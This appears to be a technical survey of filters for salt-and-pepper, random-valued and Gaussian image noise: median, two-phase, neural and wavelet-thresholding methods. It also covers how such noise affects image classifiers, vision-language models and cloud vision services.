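A median still ignores edges when it replaces a damaged pixel. Chan and colleagues' two-phase method uses the adaptive median filter only to find the damaged pixels. It then chooses all the replacement values together, minimising the sum of penalties for differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty for a difference t is |t|^1.3. Squaring the differences would penalise one jump of 100 levels ten times as much as ten steps of 10, which favours blurred edges. With the power 1.3, the penalty for the jump is only twice as large. On the Lena test image, the method raised the PSNR from 25.8 to 29.3 dB at 70% noise, and from 21.1 to 25.4 dB at 90%. But at 70% noise it took 33 minutes on a PC of the time, compared with 23 seconds for the adaptive median filter.

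Hosseini and Marvasti found a much faster way to replace damaged pixels. They give each one the value of its nearest intact pixel and then repeatedly average it with its neighbours, using more rounds for pixels farther from intact ones. Their filter reached 27.5 dB on the Lena image at 90% noise in 0.38 seconds.

### Neural networks for the same task

Networks trained to remove Gaussian noise do badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Rafiee and Farhang (2023) give three reasons in *A deep convolutional neural network for salt-and-pepper noise removal*. Such networks alter every pixel, including the intact ones. They use damaged pixels in their estimates, although a pixel that has turned black or white holds no information about its original value. Many of them also estimate the noise and subtract it from the image. This suits Gaussian noise, which is added to a pixel's value, but not salt-and-pepper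 noise, which replaces the value.

Rafiee and Farhang's own network keeps the main ideas of the classical filters. It marks every pixel with a value of 0 or 255 as damaged, then passes the image through seven stages with windows from 3×3 to 15×15. Each stage replaces a damaged pixel with a weighted average of the intact pixels nearby if there are enough of them, and otherwise leaves it to the next stage. Ordinary network layers then refine the result, and a final step puts the intact pixels back unchanged. The network learns from training images how to weight the neighbours and refine the estimates.

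On 68 grey-scale photographs, the network averaged 31.1 dB over noise densities from 10% to 95%, while the best other method, which does not use learning, averaged 29.3 dB. At 95% noise density, the gap was only 0.9 dB (23.2 against 22.3). On colour versions of the photographs, the average gap grew to 6.0 dB, perhaps because the network can use an intact red or blue value to estimate a missing green one.

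Another design puts median filters inside a neural network. *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations* (2019) reports PSNRs about 1 to 2 dB higher at noise densities between 30% and 70% than those of Noise2Noise, a method that trains without clean images. Black-and-white patterns remained very difficult to denoise at high densities because their pixels have the same two values as the noise.

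The same problem affects every detector that treats 0 and 255 as damage. Medical scans often have large black backgrounds and some fully white tissue. HosseinKhani and colleagues therefore also sort pixels into black, white and everything else, and count how many neighbours of each black or white pixel belong to a different group. They flag the pixel only if that number exceeds a threshold, so a black pixel in a black background stays as it is. Their method reached 43.8 dB on the scans at 5% noise and 38.1 dB at 20%, about 9.5 dB above the plain 3×3 median at both levels.

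### Why random-valued impulses are harder

Random-valued impulse noise can give a damaged pixel any value, so these detectors miss much of it. Suppose noise changes a pixel from 120 to 150 in a window whose intact values run from 90 to 160. The adaptive and decision-based filters would both keep the new value, because it is neither 0 nor 255 and is not the largest or smallest in the window.

A better detector compares a pixel with the neighbours closest to it in value. One such measure, ROAD, adds up the four smallest absolute differences between a pixel and its eight neighbours. An intact pixel on an edge usually has at least four neighbours on its own side, so its total is small. A pixel of 150 whose neighbours are all about 120 differs from each by about 30, so its total is about 120. However, a pixel that noise has moved by only 10 levels has a total of about 40, and intact pixels in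 ordinary texture can easily score as high.

Dong, Chan and Xu improved this measure in *A Detection Statistic for Random-Valued Impulse Noise* by summing the logarithms of the differences. Differences of up to about 8 levels then count as zero, and a difference of 32 counts half as much as one of 128, rather than a quarter as much. This raises the scores of moderately damaged pixels relative to the rest. On Lena with 40% random-valued noise, their detector missed 12,010 of about 105,000 damaged pixels and wrongly flagged 7,404 of about 157,000 intact ones. Most of the misses did little harm, as the missed pixels were wrong by 11 levels on average, compared with 78 for all damaged pixels.

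Combined with a repair step similar to the two-phase method's, this detector reached a PSNR of 29.0 dB on Lena at 60% noise, compared with 21.6 dB for the plain median. The gain was much smaller on Baboon, a close-up of an animal's face covered in fine hair, where the PSNR rose from 19.4 to 20.4 dB. Neighbouring intact pixels in such texture differ so much that a damaged pixel may not stand out.

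Repeating detection and repair helps. In *An Iterative Procedure for Removing Random-Valued Impulse Noise*, Chan, Hu and Nikolova (2004) start with high thresholds, so that the detector flags only the most obvious damage. They repair those pixels, lower the thresholds and search again, for four rounds in all. The repaired surroundings make subtler damage easier to find. On a smaller version of Lena with 50% noise, this gave 25.5 dB, compared with 22.4 dB for their detector followed by an ordinary median repair. But in *Fast Multilevel Algorithm for a Minimization Problem in Impulse Noise Removal*, Chan and Chen (2008) put the limit of such two-phase methods at about 60% for random-valued noise, compared with 90% for salt-and-pepper noise.

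### Does the median keep edges better than averaging?

In an image without noise, the median filter preserves edges better than averaging, which blurs them. Beside a straight edge between pixel values of 200 and 50, the 3×3 median returns exactly 200 on the bright side, while the mean returns 150. People often recommend the median filter for any noisy image with edges for this reason, but Arias-Castro and Donoho (2009), in *Does Median Filtering Truly Preserve Edges Better Than Linear Filtering?*, proved that this advantage does not hold in general when every pixel is noisy.

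They considered cartoon-like images of n by n pixels, in which brightness changes gradually except for jumps along a limited number of curves. Each pixel receives an independent error, for example a Gaussian one, with the same standard deviation. They compared the filters by their mean squared error on the worst image of this kind, using the best window size for each filter.

For the mean filter, the error has two main parts. Let h be the width of the window as a fraction of the image's width. Windows that cross an edge lie in a band whose area is proportional to h, and there the blurring causes errors comparable to the jump itself. Elsewhere the filter averages about (nh)² pixels, which divides the noise variance by that number. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

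$$\text{error}\approx h+\frac{1}{(nh)^2}$$

A wider window reduces the noise but blurs a larger area. The best compromise is a window width proportional to n^(−2/3), and the error then shrinks at the same rate. Arias-Castro and Donoho proved that the median filter's error also shrinks at exactly this rate.

Noise makes the median less resistant to pixels from across an edge. Suppose brightness jumps by 100 levels at an edge, and 40% of a large filter window lies across it. The mean is wrong by 40 levels on average, regardless of the noise. With Gaussian noise of sigma 10, the values from the two sides form separate groups, and the median is wrong by only about 10 levels. With sigma 100, the groups overlap almost completely, and the median is wrong by 39 levels, almost as much as the mean.

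The median filter has an advantage over the mean filter when the noise is weak compared with the edge. Arias-Castro and Donoho proved that its error becomes negligible relative to the mean filter's if the noise level tends to zero as the image grows, but not too quickly, and the edges are well separated. They used this result to design a two-pass filter. The first pass reduces the noise by taking medians over small blocks. The second applies a median filter with a much wider window to the result, where the noise is weak enough for the median to preserve edges. The worst-case error then falls as n^(−6/7), so doubling the image's width and height divides it by about 1.8, compared with 1.6 for a single pass of either filter. Two passes of averaging would not bring a similar gain, because they amount to a single weighted average.

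These theorems describe how fast the error shrinks as images grow, so two filters with the same rate can still have errors that differ by a constant factor. In the phone sensor that Azzari and colleagues measured, the noise at mid-grey was equivalent to about 12 levels out of 255. With that much noise, a median filter would blur an edge of 100 levels noticeably less than a mean filter with the same window, but it would do no better at an edge of 12 levels.

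Nor do the results conflict with the median's success against salt-and-pepper noise, which falls outside their assumptions. The proof for the median requires errors with a smooth, symmetric distribution around zero, which salt-and-pepper errors do not follow. Arias-Castro and Donoho themselves treat the suppression of outliers as a separate subject. The difference shows up even without edges. The previous section compared two kinds of noise on a uniform area of value 128, both with a PSNR of 16 dB. Calculating the effect of a 3×3 filter on each gives:

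| Noise, 16 dB before filtering | After the mean filter | After the median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.1 | 25.6 dB | 47.8 dB |
| Gaussian, sigma = 40.3 | 25.6 dB | 23.8 dB |

The mean filter divides the squared error by nine for both kinds of noise. The median removes nearly all of the salt-and-pepper noise, because a nine-pixel window rarely contains five noisy pixels of the same extreme. Against Gaussian noise, the median does slightly worse than the mean, because it uses only the order of the pixel values.

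## Wavelet thresholding and its trouble with salt-and-pepper noise

Averaging reduces Gaussian noise but blurs edges, and a median filter does much the same when the noise is strong. Wavelet thresholding converts the image into coefficients that represent brightness differences at several scales, deletes or shrinks the small ones, and converts the result back into pixels. This effectively averages many pixels in smooth areas but leaves strong edges largely unchanged. The method works well against Gaussian noise but poorly against salt-and-pepper noise.

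### The Haar transform

The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of 2×2 pixels. If the top row holds a and b and the bottom row c and d, it computes four numbers:

$$s=\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad h=\frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad v=\frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad g=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

Here s is twice the block's average, h compares left with right, v compares top with bottom, and g compares the two diagonals. A block with top row 100, 104 and bottom row 98, 102 gives s = 202, h = −4, v = 2 and g = 0. Similar sums recover the pixels, for example a = (s + h + v + g)/2 = 100. The squares of the four pixels add up to 40,824, as do the squares of the four coefficients. Because the transform preserves sums of squares, the total squared error in the coefficients equals the total squared error in the image.

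The transform turns the blocks of a 512×512 image into 65,536 averages and three times as many differences. The averages form a smaller version of the picture, 256 pixels wide, which the program transforms in the same way. The differences from this second round describe blocks of 4×4 original pixels, those from the third round describe 8×8 blocks, and so on. After four rounds, 1,024 averages remain, and the other 261,120 coefficients are differences. The differences of one orientation at one scale are called a subband. Thresholding changes only the differences.

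Longer wavelets use overlapping windows instead of separate blocks. The Haar differences respond to any slope, so a sky that brightens by two levels per pixel gives h = −2 everywhere. A longer wavelet can give zero on both steady slopes and gentle curves, which leaves fewer coefficients to keep. *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression* (Chang, Yu and Vetterli, 2000) used one that gives zero on any brightness profile that is a polynomial of degree seven or less.

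### Few large coefficients, evenly spread noise

In a 512×512 picture that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with one sharp vertical edge, at most 256 differences at the finest scale are nonzero, one for each block that the edge cuts through. The next scale has at most 128, and all scales together have at most 511. With the overall average, at most 512 numbers describe all 262,144 pixels. Photographs are less regular, but their smooth regions still produce many coefficients near zero, and their edges and texture produce a smaller number of large ones.

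Gaussian noise instead spreads evenly, with the same standard deviation in every coefficient at every scale. Each coefficient adds or subtracts four independent errors of variance σ² and halves the result, so its error has variance 4σ²/4 = σ². The plus and minus signs are arranged so that the errors of different coefficients are also independent, and the same calculation therefore applies at the next scale. The difference produced by an edge, however, grows with scale. A jump of 20 levels through the middle of a block gives a difference of 20 in a 2×2 block, 40 in a 4×4 block and 80 in an 8×8 block. With σ at 10, noise could easily hide the edge at the finest scale but not at the 8×8 scale.

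A program can therefore remove most of the noise by deleting small coefficients. There are two common rules for a coefficient w and a threshold t. Hard thresholding keeps w unchanged if its size exceeds t and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft thresholding also moves the surviving coefficients towards zero by t:

$$\eta_t(w)=\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w|-t,\,0)$$

With t = 50, hard thresholding leaves a coefficient of 63.5 unchanged, while soft thresholding reduces it to 13.5. Soft thresholding weakens real edges, but it avoids the abrupt artefacts that hard thresholding leaves where a coefficient only just passes the threshold. In tests by Chang and colleagues, soft thresholding gave clearly lower squared errors, even when they chose the hard thresholds using the clean image.

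### Choosing the threshold

The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the universal threshold, which depends only on the noise level and the number of samples n:

$$t=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The universal threshold, σ√(2 ln n), is just above the typical size of the largest of n Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. For a 512×512 image, it is about 5σ, and the chance that pure noise exceeds it anywhere in the image is about 14%. Donoho and Johnstone called soft thresholding at this level VisuShrink.

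If σ is unknown, a program can estimate it from the finest diagonal differences d:

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\mathrm{median}\,|d|}{0.6745}$$

Half of all draws from a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so on pure Gaussian noise the formula returns σ. Edges affect only a minority of blocks at this scale, so the large values they produce hardly move the median.

The universal threshold rises with the size of the image, even when the content and the noise stay the same, and it tends to smooth photographs too much. SureShrink, also by Donoho and Johnstone, instead chooses a threshold for each subband by estimating the squared error that each candidate would leave. For N noisy coefficients w, a formula by the statistician Charles Stein gives this estimate without the clean image:

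$$\mathrm{SURE}(t)=N\sigma^2-2\sigma^2\cdot\#\{i:|w_i|\le t\}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(|w_i|,t)^2$$

Suppose σ is 1 and a subband holds the coefficients 0.5, −0.8, 1.1, −0.3 and 9. Without a threshold, the estimated error is 5, the total noise variance. At t = 1.1 it falls to 0.4, because the four small coefficients are set to zero and the large one shrinks only slightly. At t = 3 it rises to 8.2, because the large coefficient shrinks too much. SureShrink uses the threshold with the lowest estimated error, but switches to the universal threshold in subbands with little apparent signal.

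Chang and colleagues derived a simpler rule, BayesShrink, from the observation that the clean coefficients of a photograph cluster sharply around zero with a few large exceptions. If the clean coefficients of a subband have standard deviation σₓ, a nearly optimal soft threshold is

$$T=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x},\qquad \sigma_x=\sqrt{\max(\sigma_y^2-\sigma^2,\,0)}$$

where σᵧ² is the mean square of the noisy coefficients. With σ = 10, a subband full of strong edges might have σᵧ = 51. Then σₓ is 50 and the threshold only 2. A quiet subband with σᵧ = 10.5 has σₓ = 3.2 and a threshold of 31. If the noisy coefficients are no larger than noise alone would make them, the rule deletes the whole subband.

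Chang and colleagues compared the rules on four photographs. On the two smoother ones, BayesShrink's squared error was within 5% of that of the best possible soft threshold, chosen using the clean image. On the two detailed ones, it was mostly within 6%, though the gap reached 20% at low noise. BayesShrink beat SureShrink in most cases, by up to about 8%. SureShrink lost mainly where it had switched to the universal threshold, and thresholds chosen by Stein's estimate alone sometimes did slightly better than BayesShrink.

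Compression can also act as a denoiser, since rounding small coefficients to zero has the same effect as a threshold. In tests with strong noise, it cut the squared error by up to about 75%. With weak noise, rounding the remaining coefficients could add more error than the threshold removed.

### What the theory guarantees

Imagine a helper who can see the clean coefficients θ and tells the program which noisy ones to keep. Keeping a coefficient leaves an expected squared error of σ², and deleting it leaves θ², so the helper always picks the smaller of the two. Tsilivis, in *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage, a review*, sets out Donoho and Johnstone's proof that soft thresholding at the universal level comes within a known factor of this ideal without any help:

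$$\mathrm{E}\sum_i(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\;\le\;(2\ln n+1)\Bigl(\sigma^2+\sum_i\min(\theta_i^2,\sigma^2)\Bigr)$$

For a 512×512 image, the factor is about 26. The picture with one vertical edge has at most 512 nonzero coefficients, so with σ = 10 the bound on the mean squared error is 5.1, compared with an error of 100 before denoising. The PSNR rises from 28 dB to at least 41 dB. But if more than about 4% of a photograph's coefficients are larger than σ, the bound exceeds 100 and no longer guarantees any improvement, though thresholding may still help a great deal.

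In *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, Donoho proved two further properties for one-dimensional signals and noted that the approach extends to higher dimensions. First, the denoised signal is at least as smooth as the original, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of samples, n, grows, so the noise leaves no false bumps. In particular, a signal that is zero everywhere comes back as exactly zero. Second, the worst-case error is within a factor proportional to log n of the best that any method could achieve. This holds across a wide range of smoothness classes at once, so the user does not need to know how smooth the signal is.

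All these results assume Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere. Tsilivis ran VisuShrink on four pictures of handwritten digits, all with a PSNR between 13 and 14 dB. It raised the PSNR by 2.3 and 1.9 dB on the two with Gaussian noise, but by only 0.7 and 0.1 dB on the two with adversarial perturbations.

### A white pixel in a 2×2 block

Salt-and-pepper noise violates the Gaussian assumption in the most direct way. Suppose one pixel in a flat area of value 128 turns white. Its block holds three pixels of 128 and one of 255, and each of the three differences has a size of

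$$\frac{255-128}{2}=63.5$$

If the rest of the image has Gaussian noise of σ = 10, the universal threshold is about 50, so all three differences survive. At the next scale, the same pixel contributes differences of only 31.75, which the threshold removes.

Ignoring the Gaussian noise in the block itself, a four-round transform with hard thresholding leaves the white pixel at 224 and darkens the other three pixels, which were correct, from 128 to 97. Soft thresholding does better because it cuts each difference to 13.5, which brings the white pixel to 149 and the others to 122. But it shrinks real detail in the same way. A vertical edge with a jump of 60 levels through a 2×2 block gives a difference of 60, which soft thresholding reduces to 10.

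A higher threshold would remove the impulse completely, but it would also remove more of the picture. Lin argues in *An Effective Denoising Method for Images Contaminated with Mixed Noise* that impulses have large wavelet coefficients and the details of edges often have small ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the impulses blurs the image.

BayesShrink has the opposite problem. In a flat area with σ = 10 and no impulses, σₓ is close to zero and the rule correctly deletes nearly all the coefficients. Salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 0.05 adds about 0.05 × 127.5², or 813, to their mean square. If the program is given the correct σ, it treats this excess as part of the image. It then estimates σₓ at about 28.5 and sets the threshold at 3.5, so it keeps the impulses as if they were texture, along with most of the Gaussian noise.

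### When the noise estimate breaks down

If σ is unknown, impulses also distort its estimate. With impulses alone at a density of 0.05, a 2×2 block has a 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, chance of containing no impulse. On a flat area, more than half of the differences are therefore exactly zero, and so is their median. The formula then gives σ = 0, so the universal threshold is also zero and the filter returns the image unchanged.

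At a density of 0.2, most blocks are damaged. Some impulses cancel within a block, but the median still comes from a damaged block, and the estimate jumps to 63.5/0.6745, or about 94. The table shows the results for a flat area of value 128 in a 512×512 image.

| Noise | Estimated σ | Universal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.2 | 94 | 470 |
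| Gaussian, σ = 10, and salt-and-pepper, p = 0.05 | about 13 | about 63 |

No difference in a 2×2 block can exceed 255, so a threshold of 470 would delete them all, even those from the sharpest edges. When the image has both kinds of noise, the impulse's coefficient of 63.5 is almost exactly at the threshold, so whether it survives depends on the Gaussian noise in the block.

Real photographs have texture, so the median is rarely zero even without noise. If this texture makes the median 2, the estimated σ is 3 and the threshold about 15, even though there is no Gaussian noise. Soft thresholding then only reduces a white pixel on mid-grey to about 215, but it removes real texture with differences below 15.

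*Comparative analysis of wavelet transform filtering systems for noise reduction* tested wavelet filters on ultrasound images with salt-and-pepper densities from 0.1% to 2%. The filters became less effective as the density rose, at a rate that depended on the wavelet. Some dependence on the wavelet is expected, because a longer wavelet spreads one damaged pixel over more coefficients of unequal size, some of which can be larger than the Haar wavelet's 63.5.

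Wavelet thresholding can work on non-Gaussian noise, so the difficulty with salt-and-pepper noise is not simply that its distribution isn't Gaussian. In *Wavelet Thresholding for Nonnecessarily Gaussian Noise*, Averkamp and Houdré (2005) proved that, as the number of samples grows, well-chosen soft thresholds have a worst-case error no larger than with Gaussian noise of the same variance, provided the errors are independent and symmetric and extreme values are rare enough. Salt-and-pepper errors on a mid-grey area very nearly meet these conditions, because they are almost symmetric and never exceed 128 levels.

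But matching the result for Gaussian noise of the same variance is a low standard. At a salt-and-pepper density of 0.05, the matching Gaussian noise has a sigma of 28.5 and a universal threshold of 142, which would remove most fine detail from a photograph. A filter that detects the damaged pixels can keep the other 95% unchanged. The theorem also concerns large samples. Coarse coefficients combine many pixels, so their errors are close to Gaussian, but the finest Haar coefficients combine only four.

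### Taking medians first

Thresholding works even less well when errors have no upper limit. *Robust Nonparametric Estimation via Wavelet Median Regression* (Brown, Cai and Zhou, 2008) gives the example of Cauchy noise, whose bell-shaped distribution has tails so heavy that it has no mean. The largest of n Gaussian errors grows only like √(log n), but the largest of n Cauchy errors grows like n, so a threshold of the usual size cannot remove it.

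They avoid the problem by taking medians before the wavelet transform. Their method divides a one-dimensional signal of n samples into about n^(3/4) equal bins and replaces each bin by its median. With m samples in a bin, and noise whose probability density at zero is f₀, the median's error is close to Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{1}{4\,m\,f_0^{\,2}}$$

The formula depends on how tightly the noise clusters around zero, not on how far its tails reach. The method then thresholds the wavelet coefficients of the medians in small groups and corrects for the slight bias that lopsided noise causes in the medians. Brown and colleagues proved that it achieves the best possible rate of improvement over a wide range of signals, without requiring knowledge of the signal's smoothness or the noise distribution.

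The proof requires noise with a continuous probability density around zero. Pure salt-and-pepper noise does not qualify because most of its errors are exactly zero, although this makes the true value easier to recover with a median. A mixture with Gaussian noise comes closer to the assumptions. On mid-grey, with Gaussian noise of σ = 10 and a salt-and-pepper density of 0.2, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 3 levels for the median of 25 pixels, compared with 11.5 for their mean.

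Binning reduces resolution. If a 512×512 image followed the same proportions, each bin would hold about 23 pixels, roughly a 5×5 square, and any smaller detail would be lost before the wavelet step began.

Averkamp and Houdré use a sliding median instead, which produces one output for every sample. A short window is enough even when the noise has very heavy tails. A single Cauchy error has no mean, but the median of thirteen has finite moments of every order below seven, including a finite variance. They proved that soft thresholding of the filtered signal then improves at the same rate as with Gaussian noise, provided that the noise is symmetric and the signal does not vary too abruptly. However, the constants are larger. Neighbouring windows share samples, so their errors are correlated, and the median adds bias wherever the signal changes.

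Donoho and Yu (2000) built the median into the transform by replacing block averages with block medians. They predicted the finer medians from the coarser ones and stored the prediction errors as coefficients. One white pixel disturbs the Haar coefficients at every scale, by 63.5, 31.75, 15.9 and so on, whereas an isolated impulse hardly reaches the coarser scales of a median transform. But the median transform is not linear, so a noisy coefficient is not simply the clean one plus noise, and the proofs for ordinary wavelets do not apply. Brown and colleagues described the method's expected error as unclear.

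### Median filter and wavelets on mixed noise

When an image contains both Gaussian noise and impulses, the usual remedy is to run an adaptive median filter and then threshold the wavelet coefficients of the result. Thresholding first would hide the damage from a detector that looks for values of 0 and 255. In the earlier example, hard thresholding leaves the white pixel at 224 and its neighbours at 97, so the detector would miss all four pixels.

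Lin tested this combination on 512×512 versions of Lena and of Barbara, a portrait with finely striped fabrics. The wavelet step used thresholds based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions. On Lena, the combination's PSNR was at least 4 dB higher than that of either the adaptive median filter or the wavelet method alone at every noise level tested, so its squared error was at least 60% lower. The results on Barbara were similar.

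A gain of that size is plausible, because each method alone removes little of one kind of noise. One of Lin's examples combined impulses at a density of 0.2 with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is a standard deviation of about 25 gray levels. Even if a filter repaired every impulse perfectly and left all other pixels alone, the remaining Gaussian noise would limit the PSNR to about 21 dB. Lin compared the combination only with its two parts, so the test does not show how it ranks against other methods for mixed noise.

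The median step also changes the noise that the wavelet step receives. The threshold assumes independent errors of equal size, but a replaced pixel carries the error of a median of its neighbours, which is usually smaller than the Gaussian noise in the pixels around it and correlated with it. *Image Restoration Using Joint Statistical Modeling in Space-Transform Domain* (2014) avoids this by using the adaptive median filter only to locate the impulses. It discards the damaged pixels and reconstructs the whole image from the rest, with a method that allows for their Gaussian noise. Its tests used a sigma of 10 and impulse densities of 40% to 50%, so the reconstruction used only about half of the pixels.

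The best combination also depends on the picture. *Image denoising by median filter in wavelet domain* (2017) compared several arrangements on five test images and found wavelet thresholding alone the weakest. A median filter alone did well on the three images with smooth surfaces. Applying the median filter before and after thresholding worked better on Barbara and a close-up of a butterfly, which are both highly textured.

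## Random noise: the accuracy it costs and what denoising restores

Random noise lowers the accuracy of classifiers trained on clean photographs, and a classifier's accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of how much it will drop. How much accuracy a denoiser restores depends on the noise, the kind of images used to train the classifier, and the number of labelled training examples.

### The noise tests in ImageNet-C

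*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established a common set of tests so that researchers could not pick settings that favoured their own methods. Its ImageNet-C collection applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three of the 15 are Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise). The others are blur, weather and digital effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the score should measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it was not trained on.

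*ConwayNet* (2026) reuses the three noise tests, adds stronger levels and lists the settings. The five mildest Gaussian levels have a sigma of 0.08 to 0.38 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 20 to 97 on a scale of 0 to 255. The shot noise test replaces each clean value x with k/c, where k is a Poisson count with mean cx, and c falls from 60 to 3 as the noise gets stronger. With c at 3, a colour value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a mid-grey value turns black 22% of the time. Even with c at 60, the shot noise is about twice as strong as in Azzari and colleagues' phone sensor at ISO 1250.

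The density of impulse noise rises from 3% to 27% and applies to each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so at 27%, about 61% of the pixels have at least one damaged value. Hendrycks and Dietterich also save all their images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Compression can shift a damaged value away from exactly 0 or 255, and a filter that looks for those two values would then miss it.

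They score a network f on a corruption c by adding up its error rates E at the five strengths s and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

A corruption error of 100% means that the network does as badly as AlexNet.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | Gaussian (CE, %) | Shot (CE, %) | Impulse (CE, %) |
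|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 80 | 82 | 83 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell by 45%, but the error on noisy images fell by only 17% to 20%. VGG-19 does better than ResNet-18 on clean images but worse on all three kinds of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images to isolate the accuracy lost to corruption. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, that loss hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets.

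### Training on one noise and testing on another

An engineer who knows what noise to expect can train the classifier on it. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed that this works well but has a narrow benefit. They trained ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. They also tested people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

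Networks trained on one distortion far outperformed people on it. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds to each pixel an error drawn evenly from a fixed range. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks reliable on unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight kinds of image, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. It reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the noise it had not seen, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

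The images with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast, so the noise was not the only thing new to a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise. But the network trained on eight kinds of image, including low-contrast ones, still failed, so the noise itself probably explains most of the failure.

Under strong uniform noise, a ResNet-152 trained on ordinary photographs labelled almost every picture a bottle, whereas people spread their wrong answers roughly evenly over the classes.

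### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, handle noise much better. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters on 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. The tests included Gaussian, shot, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise, the last of which grows stronger with brightness. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the nine models in the main comparison scored 85% to 91% on unaltered images.

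Saxena and colleagues found that these models often handle noise well. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at full strength, including every type of noise. The three exceptions were a resampling step, an elastic distortion and a zoom blur. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points at its lowest strength.

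Multiple-choice questions make these losses look smaller than they are. Without the picture, the same models still answer 38% to 45% of the MMBench questions correctly. The picture adds about 47 points on average, and mild glass blur removes about a sixth of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set that relies more on reasoning, the picture adds only 7 to 17 points, so there is less accuracy to lose when it is damaged.

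Noise is still among the more harmful common corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many corruptions, and suggested that this was because their huge training sets already contain such effects. For its own tests, it chose corruptions that affect the models more, including Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise. This is consistent with Saxena and colleagues' result, since noise can do more harm than most common corruptions but less than resampling or bending the image.

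*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes related work on CLIP, a network that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. Bao and colleagues found that as corruption gets stronger, these lists move closer together, both within and between classes. Classes closer together are easier to confuse. Tu and colleagues compared 84 versions of CLIP and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the design of the image network.

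These results weaken the case for putting a smoothing filter in front of such a model. If the model tolerates noise better than blur, the filter may remove more accuracy than it restores. But the blurs in these tests differ from the smoothing of a median or wavelet filter, so anyone considering a filter would have to measure its effect on clean and noisy images.

### Filtering images for a commercial service

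A customer of a commercial service usually cannot retrain the classifier but can filter an image before sending it. In April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tried filtering with Google's image-labelling service in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They first added salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ImageNet pictures, starting at a density of 5% and raising it 5 points at a time until every label had changed completely. A teapot with 10% noise was labelled "Biology". The average density required was 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every picture.

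As in ImageNet-C, Hosseini and colleagues damaged the three colour values of a pixel separately, so a density of 14.25% affects about 37% of the pixels. Because they tested densities in steps of 5 percentage points, the smallest sufficient density was probably a little lower than the average. For 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average noise density of 23.8%. They report similar results for Gaussian noise but do not list the strengths used.

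They then filtered the noisy images with a weighted average designed for impulse noise or a smoothing filter for Gaussian noise. They report that the service returned mostly the same labels for the filtered images as for the originals. In one example, 10% noise had changed the labels of an antelope image to "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, the service returned all eight original labels, and its confidence in each was within one percentage point of the original value.

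The experiment shows that a simple filter can restore a classifier's output without retraining, but Hosseini and colleagues do not count how many labels it restored. They also wanted the filter to preserve accuracy on clean images, but they give no results for filtered clean images.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, extended the noise tests to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They sent each service 100 pictures of cats with Gaussian noise or with salt-and-pepper noise at densities of 1% to 4%, and counted an attack as successful whenever the top label was not "cat". The success rate was about 50% on Amazon's service and close to 100% on the other three. This criterion is much easier to meet than a complete change of labels, and Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 of the 100 cats even without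 noise.

Goodman and Wei tested their defence on their own network, which distinguished tench, goldfish, white sharks and cats. More varied training images and a noise filter together raised its accuracy from 50% to 95% under salt-and-pepper noise and from 60% to 80% under Gaussian noise. The best filters were surprisingly wide for images 224 pixels across. A median filter with an 11-pixel window worked best on salt-and-pepper noise, and a Gaussian-weighted average 29 pixels wide worked best on Gaussian noise. Such wide filters erase fine detail, which a network probably doesn't need to distinguish four such different animals but would need to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog.

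Neither paper measures how many labels a filter restores on a commercial service, so Hosseini and colleagues' "mostly" remains unquantified.

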